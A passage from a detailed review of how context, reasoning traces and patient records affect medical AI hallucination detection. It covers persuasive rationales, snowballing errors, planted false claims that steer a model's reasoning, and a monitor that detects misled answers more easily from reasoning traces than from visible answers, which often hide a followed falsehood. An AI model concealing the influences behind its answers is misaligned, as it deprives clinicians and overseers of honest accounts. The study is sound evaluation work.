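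Context could also make a model say "false" less often. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the details of a lesion, both kinds of context together lowered its recall from 84% to 78% and its false-alarm rate from about 66% to 56%. Its F1 stayed at 0.67, so F1 alone doesn't show the change.

### How many statements did the models judge?

Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many pairs each model judged. At the lesion-details step, the recall figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-4B are all multiples of 0.02, such as 0.58, 0.72 and 0.84, which would fit a test with 50 false statements. If the diagnosis test also had about 50 false statements and as many true ones, chance alone could easily change balanced accuracy by 5 points or more. Gemini's fall and Qwen's gain would then both be too small to trust.

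Gemini's rise in false alarms from 33% to 58% would be harder to attribute to chance. The test therefore gives better evidence that the threshold moved than that sensitivity stayed the same, since a test of this size could have missed a real change of a few points in sensitivity.

The share of false statements in the tests is also uncertain. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that precision can't fall below a minimum that depends on recall and on p:

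P ≥ p·R / (1 − p + p·R).

At the lesion-identification step, two thirds of the statements in the dataset are false. Qwen's recall there was 0.94 with the previous step added. Even if it had called every true statement false, its precision would have been about 0.65, but the published figure is 0.53. Several other scores at that step are also impossible with that share of false statements. Either the figures contain errors or the models judged a selection with a smaller share of false statements, perhaps a balanced one.

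This uncertainty affects any comparison with the constant answer, which would score 0.80 at the lesion-identification step with the dataset's mix but 0.667 with a balanced mix. All published scores at the diagnosis step are consistent with the 1 : 1 mix. Gemini's balanced accuracy would have fallen at that step if more than about 43% of the statements were false, and Qwen's gain from the previous step would remain unless more than about two thirds were false.

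### Rationales that seem to persuade

Nguyen and colleagues interpret their results on rationales differently from their results on other kinds of context. They argue that a fluent, clinical-sounding explanation overrides the information the model gets from the image, an effect they call "persuasion over evidence". Their main support is that recall fell when a clinician wrote the rationale.

| Model | No rationale: P, R, F1 | Model-written: P, R, F1 | Clinician-written: P, R, F1 |
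|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50, 0.88, 0.64 | 0.51, 0.96, 0.67 | 0.48, 0.70, 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50, 0.96, 0.66 | 0.53, 0.98, 0.69 | 0.47, 0.74, 0.57 |
| MedM-VL 3D | 0.48, 0.90, 0.63 | 0.47, 0.86, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.72, 0.53 |
| MedM-VL 2D | 0.38, 0.60, 0.46 | 0.36, 0.57, 0.45 | 0.37, 0.58, 0.45 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0.49, 0.84, 0.62 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.43, 0.76, 0.55 |

In the text of the paper, the F1 of the two Gemini models falls to 0.57 from 0.67 and 0.69, their scores with a model-written rationale. The drop from their scores with no rationale, 0.64 and 0.66, is smaller but still substantial.

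A model that can't tell true statements from false ones has a precision equal to the share of statements that are false. If half the statements in this test were false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision of 0.50 means it performed at chance without a rationale, rejecting 88% of false and true statements alike. With the clinician's rationale, it rejected 70% of the false statements and about 76% of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 47%. On this reading, the rationale made the model more likely to accept statements in general, and there was hardly any visual judgment for it to override.

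With the model-written rationales, both Gemini models instead rejected even more false statements. This fits poorly with the claim that models adopt the explanations they are given. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these rationales were too generic to persuade, but that would explain unchanged recall better than higher recall.

This rereading depends on what share of the statements were false, and the paper gives neither that share for this experiment nor the step of the dataset the statements came from. If only a third were false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy would have been about 72% without a rationale and 66% with the clinician's, so it would have had a real ability to tell false statements from true ones and lost some of it. The share can't be much above half, because MedM-VL 2D's precision would then be lower than the formula from Boyd and colleagues allows. Every step of the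 dataset has at least as many false statements as true ones, which suggests an even split if the test followed the dataset. But an even split also implies that MedM-VL 2D, without a rationale, called 98% of the true statements false and only 60% of the false ones. It would be strange for a model to be wrong so consistently, which is some reason to suspect that fewer than half the statements were false.

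A change of threshold alone doesn't explain Med-Flamingo's result, whatever the mix of true and false statements. If a model has any sensitivity, needing more doubt before it rejects a statement should make it reject fewer statements and be right more often when it does. With model-written rationales, Med-Flamingo's recall fell from 0.84 to 0.24 and its precision from 0.49 to 0.20. On balanced data, it would have rejected 24% of the false statements and 96% of the true ones. As Laubrock points out, a shifted threshold affects all items alike and can't push a judge's sensitivity below chance. The rationales must have affected Med-Flamingo's verdicts on true and false statements differently.

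Adoption could be the explanation if the rationales supported the false statements well and the true ones poorly. The paper doesn't make clear what the rationales attached to true statements contained. If every rationale supported the statement it accompanied, a model that adopted them all would accept more true and more false statements, and its scores would look the same as if its threshold had changed. Rationales against a statement would help distinguish adoption from a change of threshold, because a model that adopts them should reject more statements.

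### Detailed explanations can also raise suspicion

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this comparison outside medicine, using known labels. They had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of real reviews. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and when it broke one, the models could always see a review that exposed the error. Some recommendations came with an account of how an assistant had supposedly reached them. The account always supported the recommendation, and its longest version included a false claim that the assistant had verified the broken requirement.

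The models caught 99% of the errors without an account and all of them with the longest one, whereas they should have missed more if they had adopted such accounts. Their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity stayed roughly level, with d′ going from 2.42 to 2.68, but the response criterion, c, fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues estimate that among 1,000 recommendations, half of them correct, a detailed account prevents about 7 missed errors and adds about 105 false alarms.

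The effect varied greatly between models. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for an open Qwen model, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two versions of Claude Opus. About 60% of the false alarms came with an explanation that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated that explanation and cut false alarms sharply, but false alarms still rose in the three open models as the accounts became more detailed.

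These errors were easy to catch, and recall was so close to 100% that the experiment had little room to show a change in sensitivity. Checking a detail about a lesion against a scan may be much harder than finding a complaint about prices in a review. A confident account could make a model miss a false detail about a lesion even if it doesn't make the model miss errors about reviews.

Laubrock tested context that ought to affect only the threshold. He told models what share of the German texts were AI-written, which reveals nothing about any particular text. Base models shifted their answers less than the stated share justified, while most of their post-trained assistant versions shifted more. Telling a medical checker that errors are common in a batch of reports could similarly raise its recall without making it better at distinguishing errors from correct statements.

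Some interventions affect sensitivity and the threshold at once. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changes only the threshold. Across 168,000 trials with three models, a higher temperature shifted the threshold but also raised sensitivity. Added text could likewise do both, so a rise in false alarms doesn't rule out an improvement in sensitivity.

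### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Patient histories can affect how radiologists read scans in a similar way. The University of Washington (1996) announced an experiment by Joann Elmore and colleagues in which ten radiologists read mammograms twice, five months apart, with different information about the patients. Overall diagnostic accuracy did not change, although Elmore said that knowing the history made radiologists "much less accurate". A worrying history led to more follow-up tests for women without cancer, and a reassuring one led to fewer for women who had it. The histories seem to have shifted the radiologists' threshold for follow-up in the direction they suggested.

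Most of the wider literature finds context more helpful. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies, 16 of them on accuracy, and concluded that clinical information improves interpretation. In one of those studies, eight readers interpreted 109 X-ray examinations with and without the patient's history, and their average AUC was 0.84 with it and 0.75 without it. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so a change of threshold alone can't explain the difference.

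Other studies in the review were less encouraging. In one, radiologists read ambiguous chest X-rays of children. A history suggesting bronchiolitis led them to report more signs of it on normal films but not on films of children who had it. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* reports more promising results for detecting metastases. With the history, recall rose from 48% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 8%, but there were about 49 positive cases and neither change was statistically significant.

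Measuring AUC requires graded judgments, such as a reader's confidence that a lesion is present. The published scores for *Med-StepBench* use only the models' verdicts, which give one recall and one false-alarm rate for each condition. If the models had also rated how likely each statement was to be false, Nguyen and colleagues could have checked directly whether context improved how well those ratings separated false statements from true ones or only moved the threshold for answering "false".

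## Whether earlier reasoning corrects errors or carries them forward

In the kidney example, the model read a true line from an earlier step of the analysis before it judged the statement about a lesion. It could instead have read its own hasty guess from earlier in the conversation, or a colleague's argument for a tumour. All of these are earlier reasoning, but they differ in who wrote them and whether anyone checked them.

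| Earlier reasoning | Who wrote it | Who checked it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before an answer | The model, in the same reply | Nobody | A prompt asks the model to think step by step |
| Earlier output fed back | The model, in a previous turn or run | Nobody | A chatbot rereads its own advice |
| An argument | A clinician or another model | Perhaps nobody | A rationale for a lesion that isn't there |
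| A verified finding | The benchmark's authors | Clinicians | The previous step in *Med-StepBench* |

A verified finding can supply information that a model missed in the image. In *Med-StepBench*, the correct description of the lesion seems to have done this for Qwen3-VL-4B but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The reasoning steps a model writes add no new information about the patient, but they can still help, because a model may need to write down two facts it knows before it can combine them. The steps can also be false. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety*, which tested older models on medical questions, reports average hallucination rates in step-by-step reasoning of 35.3% for GPT-4 and 78.6% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, which tested the later GPT-4o on three tasks with hospital records, a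 judge model found hallucinations in 7.7% of its reasoning traces, or about one in 13. The difference between the two papers' rates doesn't measure progress, because the tasks and the judging differ.

### How an early answer shapes the explanation

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. If x is the input and w1 to wn are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

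P(w1, …, wn | x) = P(w1 | x) × P(w2 | x, w1) × … × P(wn | x, w1, …, wn−1).

Each token therefore depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has just produced. If a reply begins with "No", the most probable continuation is a reason for that answer. The formula does not distinguish words the model wrote from words someone else supplied, so the model's own mistake can influence the rest of the reply just as a false sentence in the prompt can.

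Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether any US senator matched a description, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. They chose questions that they expected no model could work out in a single step. GPT-4 still began 95.67% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and then justified that answer, which was often wrong. In one reply, it said that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 answered correctly that it isn't.

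GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.87%. In separate sessions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67%. GPT-4 therefore made a false claim that it could recognise as false in a separate session on roughly 73 of every 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations.

In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues asked only about false claims, and not about true ones such as real factors of a number that isn't prime, so some of the 87% may come from a tendency to answer "no". A similar habit could explain the low accuracy, because all 500 questions in a set had the same right answer, and a model that tended to begin with the opposite answer would get nearly all of them wrong.

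Asking the models to think step by step made them reason before answering and removed most of the errors. The error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. Zhang and colleagues stress that about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still included a claim it could recognise as false, but it made far fewer errors, at most about 13 in every 100 questions compared with 73 before. The models' remaining errors began in the reasoning. ChatGPT, for example, listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the invented flight in its route.

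Both models are now old, and developers have since trained models to write a long analysis before they answer. The order still matters in a detection prompt, because a model asked for its verdict first is likely to use the explanation to defend it. Asking for the analysis first gives the model a chance to revise its judgement before it answers.

### Two large studies of step-by-step prompting

Kim and colleagues found that asking models for step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons they tested. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, a similar request lowered the average score of 82 out of 95 models (86.3%). The two percentages are not directly comparable because the studies differed in their tasks and in what was counted.

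| | Kim and colleagues | *Why Chain of Thought Fails* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 95 |
| Tasks | Seven *Med-HALT* tasks: exam-style reasoning and recall of PubMed titles and links | 87 datasets of clinical text in nine languages |
| Comparison | The question alone, or with "Let's think step by step" | An instruction to give only the answer, or to reason first |
| Measure | Hallucinations | Accuracy, F1 or word overlap, depending on the task |
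| What the headline figure counts | Comparisons with a statistically significant reduction | Models whose average score fell by any amount |

The choice of models can't be the main reason for the disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 benefited from step-by-step prompting in Kim and colleagues' tests but lost 2.1 points on clinical text. On the clinical text, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6.

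The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. To answer an exam question, a model may have to connect a symptom to a disease, the disease to a drug and the drug to a side effect, and writing out these links should help. Many of the clinical datasets ask the model to find something in a note, such as every event of a certain type with all its details. The answer is already in the note, so extra steps mainly give the model opportunities to paraphrase it or drop a detail. Incorrect replies contained a disproportionate number of figures, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count, which suggests that models often got these details wrong.

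The measures differ just as much, so a lower score on the clinical datasets doesn't necessarily mean more hallucinations. For extraction, a model gets credit only if it recovers an item with all its attributes, so an omission lowers the score as much as a fabrication. For question answering and summaries, the score measures word overlap between the reply and a reference text. A true answer therefore loses points if it uses unusual words, while changing a single "no" to "yes" can make an answer false but leave most of its score intact.

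Some of the loss may also come from the format of the replies. The scoring scripts had to find the final answer after a page of analysis, and one part of the study included only models that gave valid replies more than 90% of the time when asked to reason. This restriction suggests that other models often failed to give an answer the scripts could use, but such failures are only weak evidence that they misunderstood the note.

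Finally, counting every model with a lower score treats small losses the same as large ones. The 82 models counted include a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that lost 0.1 points, although the uncertainty in its score was about 0.8 points either way. The general direction is still convincing because only 13 models improved, none by more than 2.2 points. The direction also stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the prompts four ways for each task and retested several open models.

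Some Qwen3 models have built-in reasoning that a user can switch on or off, and the study ran six of them both ways. With reasoning off and an instruction to give only the answer, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.9. It scored 33.3 when asked to reason step by step, and 40.0 with its built-in reasoning switched on. Built-in reasoning raised all six models' scores on the same clinical tasks by 1.7 to 6.1 points, but all six scored lower when they were also asked for a visible analysis.

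Reasoning itself therefore doesn't seem to make models worse at reading clinical text. Instructing them to write out the steps in the reply harmed these scores. Built-in reasoning comes from training that rewards correct final answers, and it stays separate from the reply that the script scores. Either difference could explain the gain. The results for models such as DeepSeek-R1 don't compare reasoning with no reasoning, because these models reason before answering regardless of the prompt.

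Neither study settles whether step-by-step reasoning improves hallucination detection. The closest task in Kim and colleagues' set is the false confidence test, in which a model judges whether a suggested answer is right, but the 86.4% figure also includes tasks that test only recall. In the closest clinical datasets, a model decides whether one text follows from another, but the overall averages also include extraction and summarization tasks.

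### Do longer analyses accumulate errors?

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* attributes the losses from chain-of-thought prompting partly to errors that build up over long reasoning. Each model's replies were sorted by reasoning length, and their scores were compared with those of the answer-only prompt on the same items. GPT-4o lost about 5% with its shortest traces and about 15% with its longest. Models also lost less when the medical terms in their reasoning matched those in the note.

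This pattern could come from errors building up gradually or, more simply, from a model writing more when it is already confused. Comparing the two prompts on the same items controls for how hard each item is to answer directly, but not for how hard it is to reason about. The judge model's verdicts don't settle the question either. A clinical expert confirmed about 97% of the hallucinations it flagged, but an unsupported claim in a trace may not have caused the wrong answer.

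The expert did notice models treating a condition from the patient's past as a current one, a mistake that could easily carry forward. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the errors that remained in their tests to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than to gaps in knowledge.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) also reports that models with explicit reasoning carry false premises forward. Seven reasoning models hallucinated in 68.7% of cases on average, compared with 64.7% for the other eight models. The two groups also differ in training, so the 4-point gap may have nothing to do with reasoning. Both rates are high by design, since the 131 prompts were ones on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated every time, according to the journal version. If anything, that selection should have made the prompts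 harder for the models without explicit reasoning, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also lack it.

### Planting an error and following it through the reasoning

Experimenters can test whether an early mistake in a reasoning trace causes a wrong answer by inserting the mistake. Linzmayer and Elhadad came close to doing this when they compared false clinical claims with bare assertions such as "The correct answer is D" on *MedMisBench* questions. The prompt always told the model to think step by step before answering, so the models had a chance to reject the falsehood as they reasoned.

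The table compares how often the models chose the wrong option supported by each kind of false sentence with how often they chose that option without the sentence. R1-14B is the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | No added sentence | False clinical claim | False bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

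Reasoning didn't prevent the errors. Whether it reduced them is unknown, because Linzmayer and Elhadad didn't test the models without reasoning.

They measured how often answers change by themselves, which *MedMisBench* had left open. They took 444 questions that R1-14B had answered correctly without an added sentence and ran each one unchanged up to nine more times. The model answered wrongly in 20.5% of these repeats, but it chose the option that the false sentence would have endorsed in only 5.2%. After a false clinical claim, 73.9% of its answers to the same questions were wrong and 69.4% went to the endorsed option. After a false assertion, the figures were 87.6% and 86.0%. Random variation therefore inflates a weak model's flip rate considerably, but the false sentence causes almost all of the movement towards the endorsed option.

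Linzmayer and Elhadad next tested where in the reasoning the false sentence begins to affect the answer. They selected 40 traces, 20 for each kind of false sentence, in which R1-14B had chosen the wrong option that the sentence endorsed but never mentioned the sentence itself. They removed the false sentence from the question and cut each trace at every fourth sentence. For each cut, they placed the preceding reasoning under the question, as though the model had just written it. They then had R1-14B continue 30 times and counted how often it reached the wrong answer.

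Since the false sentence is no longer in the input, it can influence these new answers only through the reasoning it shaped. If the first ten sentences of a trace lead to the wrong answer in 6 of 30 runs and the first forty lead to it in 24 of 30, the error entered the reasoning between the tenth and fortieth sentences. The technique works because a model continues from whatever text it is given, as the formula above shows.

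With false clinical claims, the wrong answer reached even odds about 35% of the way through the trace, or roughly sentence 31 in a median trace of 88 sentences. With bare assertions, it reached even odds at about 72%, or roughly sentence 53 in a median trace of 74.

A false clinical claim thus seems to become part of the analysis early, and a third of the reasoning is enough to mislead a run that never saw the claim. With a false assertion, the analysis stays fairly sound for longer, and the assertion seems to act nearer the conclusion, where the model has to choose an answer letter. This would help explain why warnings about dubious medical facts might do little against the assertion, since it contains no such facts.

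The evidence for this difference in timing is limited. It comes from 40 traces of one fairly small model, selected because they did not reveal the sentence's influence. Such traces are unusual, particularly for clinical claims, which a model normally repeats when it accepts them. The comparison also lacked control traces from ordinary questions. Any analysis is likely to point more strongly to its answer as it nears the end, so the late rise under assertions could be normal.

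The evidence that errors carry forward at all is stronger, because the false sentence could have reached the new answers only through the trace. In systems that work through a case in stages, if a hospital removes a wrong document from the input but keeps the notes the model made while reading it, the model can go on making the same mistake. Checking the current input for false documents would not reveal the problem.

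### Sound reasoning can also pull a model back

Linzmayer and Elhadad also ran the experiment in reverse. They took 40 other traces in which R1-14B had resisted the false sentence and pasted increasingly long portions of them under the question, with the false sentence still in place. If earlier reasoning can correct errors, the wrong answer should become less likely as the model receives more of the sound analysis.

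With false clinical claims, the probability of the wrong answer fell to one half about 29% of the way through the trace and ended at 3%. With assertions, it fell to one half 55% of the way through and ended at 28%. So even with a complete analysis that had originally led to a different answer, R1-14B still often gave the asserted answer.

These traces have the same limits as the others, and Linzmayer and Elhadad favoured questions on which the false sentence had been especially effective, so that there was an error to correct. But in both experiments the model followed the reasoning it was given, moving towards the wrong answer when a falsehood had shaped that reasoning and away from it when the reasoning was sound. This is close to the view that models adopt whatever the context says, except that a bare assertion sometimes influences them more than a page of analysis does.

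### What a reader can see

A clinician who reads a model's reasoning could in principle spot where a false sentence enters it. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the reasoning traces of the two open models mentioned the false sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's full trace, so only its visible answers could be inspected. Across all three models, visible answers mentioned a false clinical claim in 46% to 90% of cases, much more often than they mentioned a false assertion.

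When a visible answer doesn't mention a false sentence from the input, whether the model followed that sentence depends on its type. The model chose the endorsed option only 2% to 15% of the time when the answer omitted a false clinical claim, but it followed an unmentioned false assertion in 61% to 88% of cases. A reader who doesn't know what was in the input therefore can't tell whether the model resisted a false sentence or followed it.

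A second model checked for misled answers, using a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary answers. It caught 78% of the misled answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, but at most 32% when it read any model's visible answers. The second model used guidance that Linzmayer and Elhadad had developed on the same data.

### Earlier turns of a conversation

In a conversation, the model receives its previous replies as input with every new message. A wrong answer from the first turn is therefore part of the earlier reasoning it receives in the fifth, and the user may have agreed with it in between. Lu and colleagues imitate this situation with the false reassurance about chest pain in their benchmark, but they did not run the unaltered conversation for comparison.

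Linzmayer and Elhadad added one sentence to one question, and they say their results may not apply to conversations. They cite *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* by Manczak and colleagues (2025), which evaluates medical models over several turns, as early work on how susceptible models are in that setting. They also point to research on persuasion outside medicine which suggests that their main result could reverse in conversation, with evidence swaying a model more than a bare assertion. One possible reason is that a user who keeps adding reasons gives the model new information at each turn, while repeating an assertion adds none.

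A small extension of the snowballing experiment would fill a gap in the research on hallucination detection. Zhang and colleagues asked a model about its false claims in a new session, but they didn't ask the same question in the original conversation, with the wrong answer still in context. Running both versions would show how many false statements a model rejects in a new session but not in the original conversation. The test would also need true statements from the model's correct replies, because a model asked to check its own work may reject those too.

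## Whether patient records make the check more reliable

A model's earlier reasoning can contain unchecked mistakes. A patient's record may seem safer to give a model because people who examined the patient wrote it. How much safer it is depends on whose record it is and what the model uses it for.

In the kidney example, the woman's chart could be the standard of truth. If a discharge summary mentions a lesion in her left kidney, the model has to decide whether her other notes support that, and the statement counts as correct only if they do. The chart could also serve only as background. If the statement is about today's scan, an old diagnosis of kidney cancer makes a lesion more likely, but the statement still has to be checked against the scan. Patient histories served as background in the mammogram experiment, where they shifted the radiologists' threshold without improving their overall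 accuracy.

A search program could also fetch other patients' records because they resemble hers. *Med-StepBench* supplied such cases mixed with passages from medical documents.

### Accurate reports about other patients

Accurate reports from other patients can still mislead a model that is checking a statement about one patient. Suppose the program searches an archive for "there is a lesion in the left kidney" and returns the five closest reports. Nearly all of them will describe lesions in the left kidney, because the program searched for those words. It would return the same five reports if the patient's left kidney were healthy, so the model has no reason to accept the statement because of them.

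Searching for records with scans like the patient's can provide some evidence about whether she has a lesion, since scans of healthy and diseased kidneys differ. If the closest match shows a lesion for 60% of patients who have one and for 20% of those who don't, a match with a lesion triples the odds. If 5% of patients have a lesion, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. The lesion is still unlikely, even though the model's context includes an accurate report of one in a similar patient. Four more matches would add less than four times as much evidence, because the program chose them all for resembling the same scan.

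The two record-based checkers below avoid this problem by using only the patient's own record.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks text about a patient against that patient's notes. They tested it on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they used two versions of the discharge summary's account of the hospital stay, the original by a clinician and a new one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes.

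VeriFact splits a summary into statements, which are either its original sentences or short, single-fact claims that Llama writes from the text. It splits the patient's other notes in the same way. For each statement, a search program finds up to 50 of the most relevant entries in the notes. Llama then compares the statement with these entries and labels it "supported" if they fully support it, "not supported" if they contradict it or only partially support it, and "not addressed" if the notes don't mention the matter.

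One of Llama's summaries was about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to the summary, doctors intubated him because his septic shock was getting worse. The search returned nursing entries showing that doctors had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards, so VeriFact marked the claim as not supported.

Breaking up the text can itself cause errors. Another summary listed several tests and then several diseases that they had ruled out. Llama turned part of this into the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that test cannot show. Cutting the text into sentences caused more trouble with clinicians' writing, where 19.8% of the sentences were fragments, instructions, questions or vague remarks that can't be true or false, compared with 0.4% of the rewritten claims.

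### Does VeriFact outperform clinicians?

Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the 13,290 statements. Three of them judged each statement, and the majority verdict became its reference label. VeriFact's best agreement with the reference labels was 92.7%, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that VeriFact checks text against a record better than the average clinician does.

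The two percentages aren't comparable because the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for short claims. More importantly, VeriFact's verdicts were compared with a majority vote, while each clinician's were compared with those of one colleague, who also makes mistakes.

A fairer figure for the clinicians can be worked out. When three people choose between two labels, they are either unanimous or split two to one. In a split, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three people are on the majority side. If A is the average agreement between pairs, the average person agrees with the majority in a share

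(1 + A) / 2

of cases. With three labels, all three people sometimes disagree, which lowers the result by at most about 3 points here.

| Author of the summary | Unit | Two clinicians | One clinician and the reference (at most) | VeriFact and the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Llama | Sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Clinician | Claims | 73.3% | 87% | 65% |
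| Clinician | Sentences | 66.6% | 83% | 67% |

VeriFact was about as good as an individual clinician on Llama's sentences, a few points worse on Llama's claims, and much worse on text that clinicians wrote. The clinicians had some advantage, because each one's vote helped decide the reference label. VeriFact had a smaller advantage, because Chung and colleagues picked its best settings using the same data, although several other settings scored within a point of the best.

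The reference labels are least certain for the statements that a hallucination detector most needs to catch. For 3,402 statements, at least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported". The published agreement rates imply that all three chose it for only about 6% of these. Some of the disagreements were about whether to call a statement "not supported" or "not addressed", and others may have been one clinician's mistakes. But researchers can't show that a system detects unsupported statements well if clinicians seldom agree on which statements are unsupported.

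VeriFact also had trouble telling the two negative labels apart. When Chung and colleagues merged them, agreement on clinicians' claims rose from 65% to 79%. That is still well below the 89% for Llama's claims with merged labels, probably mainly because clinicians knew things the notes didn't contain. MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care and reports on imaging and heart tests, but none from ordinary wards or outpatient visits. A clinician could also have learned something at the bedside and put it only in the summary, and VeriFact can't confirm such a statement even if it is true.

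### More of the record helps

VeriFact's agreement with clinicians depended most on how many entries it retrieved from the patient's record. With one of the best search methods, agreement on Llama's claims rose from 70.9% with five entries to 88.8% with 50, and Chung and colleagues think more entries might have raised it further. When the 50 entries came only from the current hospital stay, agreement was 83.6%.

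Most of Llama's claims were supported, so the errors with five entries were probably mostly true claims wrongly flagged because the search had missed their evidence. If so, a longer extract from the right patient's record lowers the false-alarm rate, as the first position on supplied context predicts. But agreement alone can't rule out that the extra entries also made Llama more likely to accept false claims.

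Other researchers can now test this because Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the clinicians' labels, the system's verdicts and the entries that Llama read for each verdict in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. The dataset matches the final journal version of the study and includes 13,070 statements, along with verdicts from several other models. Researchers can use it to calculate recall and the false-alarm rate for each number of entries.

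### Organising the record as a graph

*CuraView* turns the patient's record into a graph before checking a discharge summary. A language model extracts diagnoses, drugs, test results and other items from the hospital's tables and links the related ones. For each sentence in the discharge summary, the system retrieves the 20 most similar items, their direct neighbours and summaries of the clusters they belong to. The links are meant to bring together facts from different tables, such as a prescription and an allergy to the same drug.

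A version of Qwen3-14B with extra training then grades the sentence as explicitly supported, indirectly supported, unsupported or contradicted. *CuraView* treats contradictions as the most critical for safety. In a test on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the F1 for contradictions was 0.831, with 90.9% recall and 76.5% precision.

Two simpler methods scored 0.639 and 0.631. The first retrieved passages from the record by ordinary text search and used a model to judge whether they supported the sentence. The second generated questions from the sentence, answered them from the record and compared the answers.

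*CuraView* credits the graph with much of this advantage, but the simpler methods differed in other ways too. They used Qwen3-Plus, a commercial model with no extra training for the task. They were also scored on all inconsistent sentences, not only on contradictions, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's other results allow a closer comparison.

| Judge | How it got the record | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate if 40% of sentences are false |
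|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Plus | Text search | 84% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 52% |
| Qwen3-Plus | Graph | 83% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | Graph | 75% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | Graph | 84% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 13% |

In the rows with the graph, both unsupported and contradicted sentences count as errors. The last column is an estimate because *CuraView* doesn't give the share of false sentences in the test, though its program falsifies 40% of sentences by default.

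When the judge stayed the same, replacing text search with the graph raised F1 by only about 0.02. Replacing Qwen3-Plus with the smaller Qwen model as the judge made a much bigger difference, even before any extra training.

How the graph is built may still matter. The first version split one patient's record into 240 items, with a separate entry for each blood value and three for the patient. New instructions grouped related blood values, kept a single entry for the patient and gave each concept one name, which left 58 items. *CuraView* reports that this raised F1 from 0.553 to 0.791. The record was the same in both versions, which suggests that a model can fail to use evidence because of how a program presents it.

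The extra training mostly helped the model distinguish between types of error. Before training, Qwen3-14B caught 75% of all errors but correctly labelled only 43% of the contradictions. It probably labelled many contradictions as unsupported, much as VeriFact confused its two negative labels.

### When the record doesn't mention something

A language model inserted all the errors in *CuraView*'s main test, and most of them contradicted a specific entry in the patient record, for example by changing a dose or blood sugar value. Errors in real summaries may be different. When *CuraView* checked summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, had written for 25 patients, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences. It classed 38 of these as invented facts, which the record neither supports nor contradicts.

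No physician reviewed these 45 sentences, so some may be true. With a false-alarm rate of 13%, the system would flag about 20 of 154 sentences even if all of them were true. *CuraView* describes one such mistake from its main test, involving a sentence about a patient who received intravenous fluids for dehydration. The system flagged the sentence because the procedure records had no entry for the fluids, although the discharge instructions implied the treatment.

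Patient records leave out many things that happened. If an entry is correct, a statement that contradicts it is likely to be false, but a missing entry may mean only that nobody recorded the event or that the search didn't find it. Flagging every statement that has no matching entry produces false alarms, while flagging none of them misses the kind of error that *CuraView* found most often in Meditron's summaries.

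### When the record is wrong

VeriFact treats the patient's notes as true. Chung and colleagues point out that records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text that clinicians have copied and pasted. A clinician may correct a mistake in a new note, but the old notes stay in the record, and VeriFact can retrieve them.

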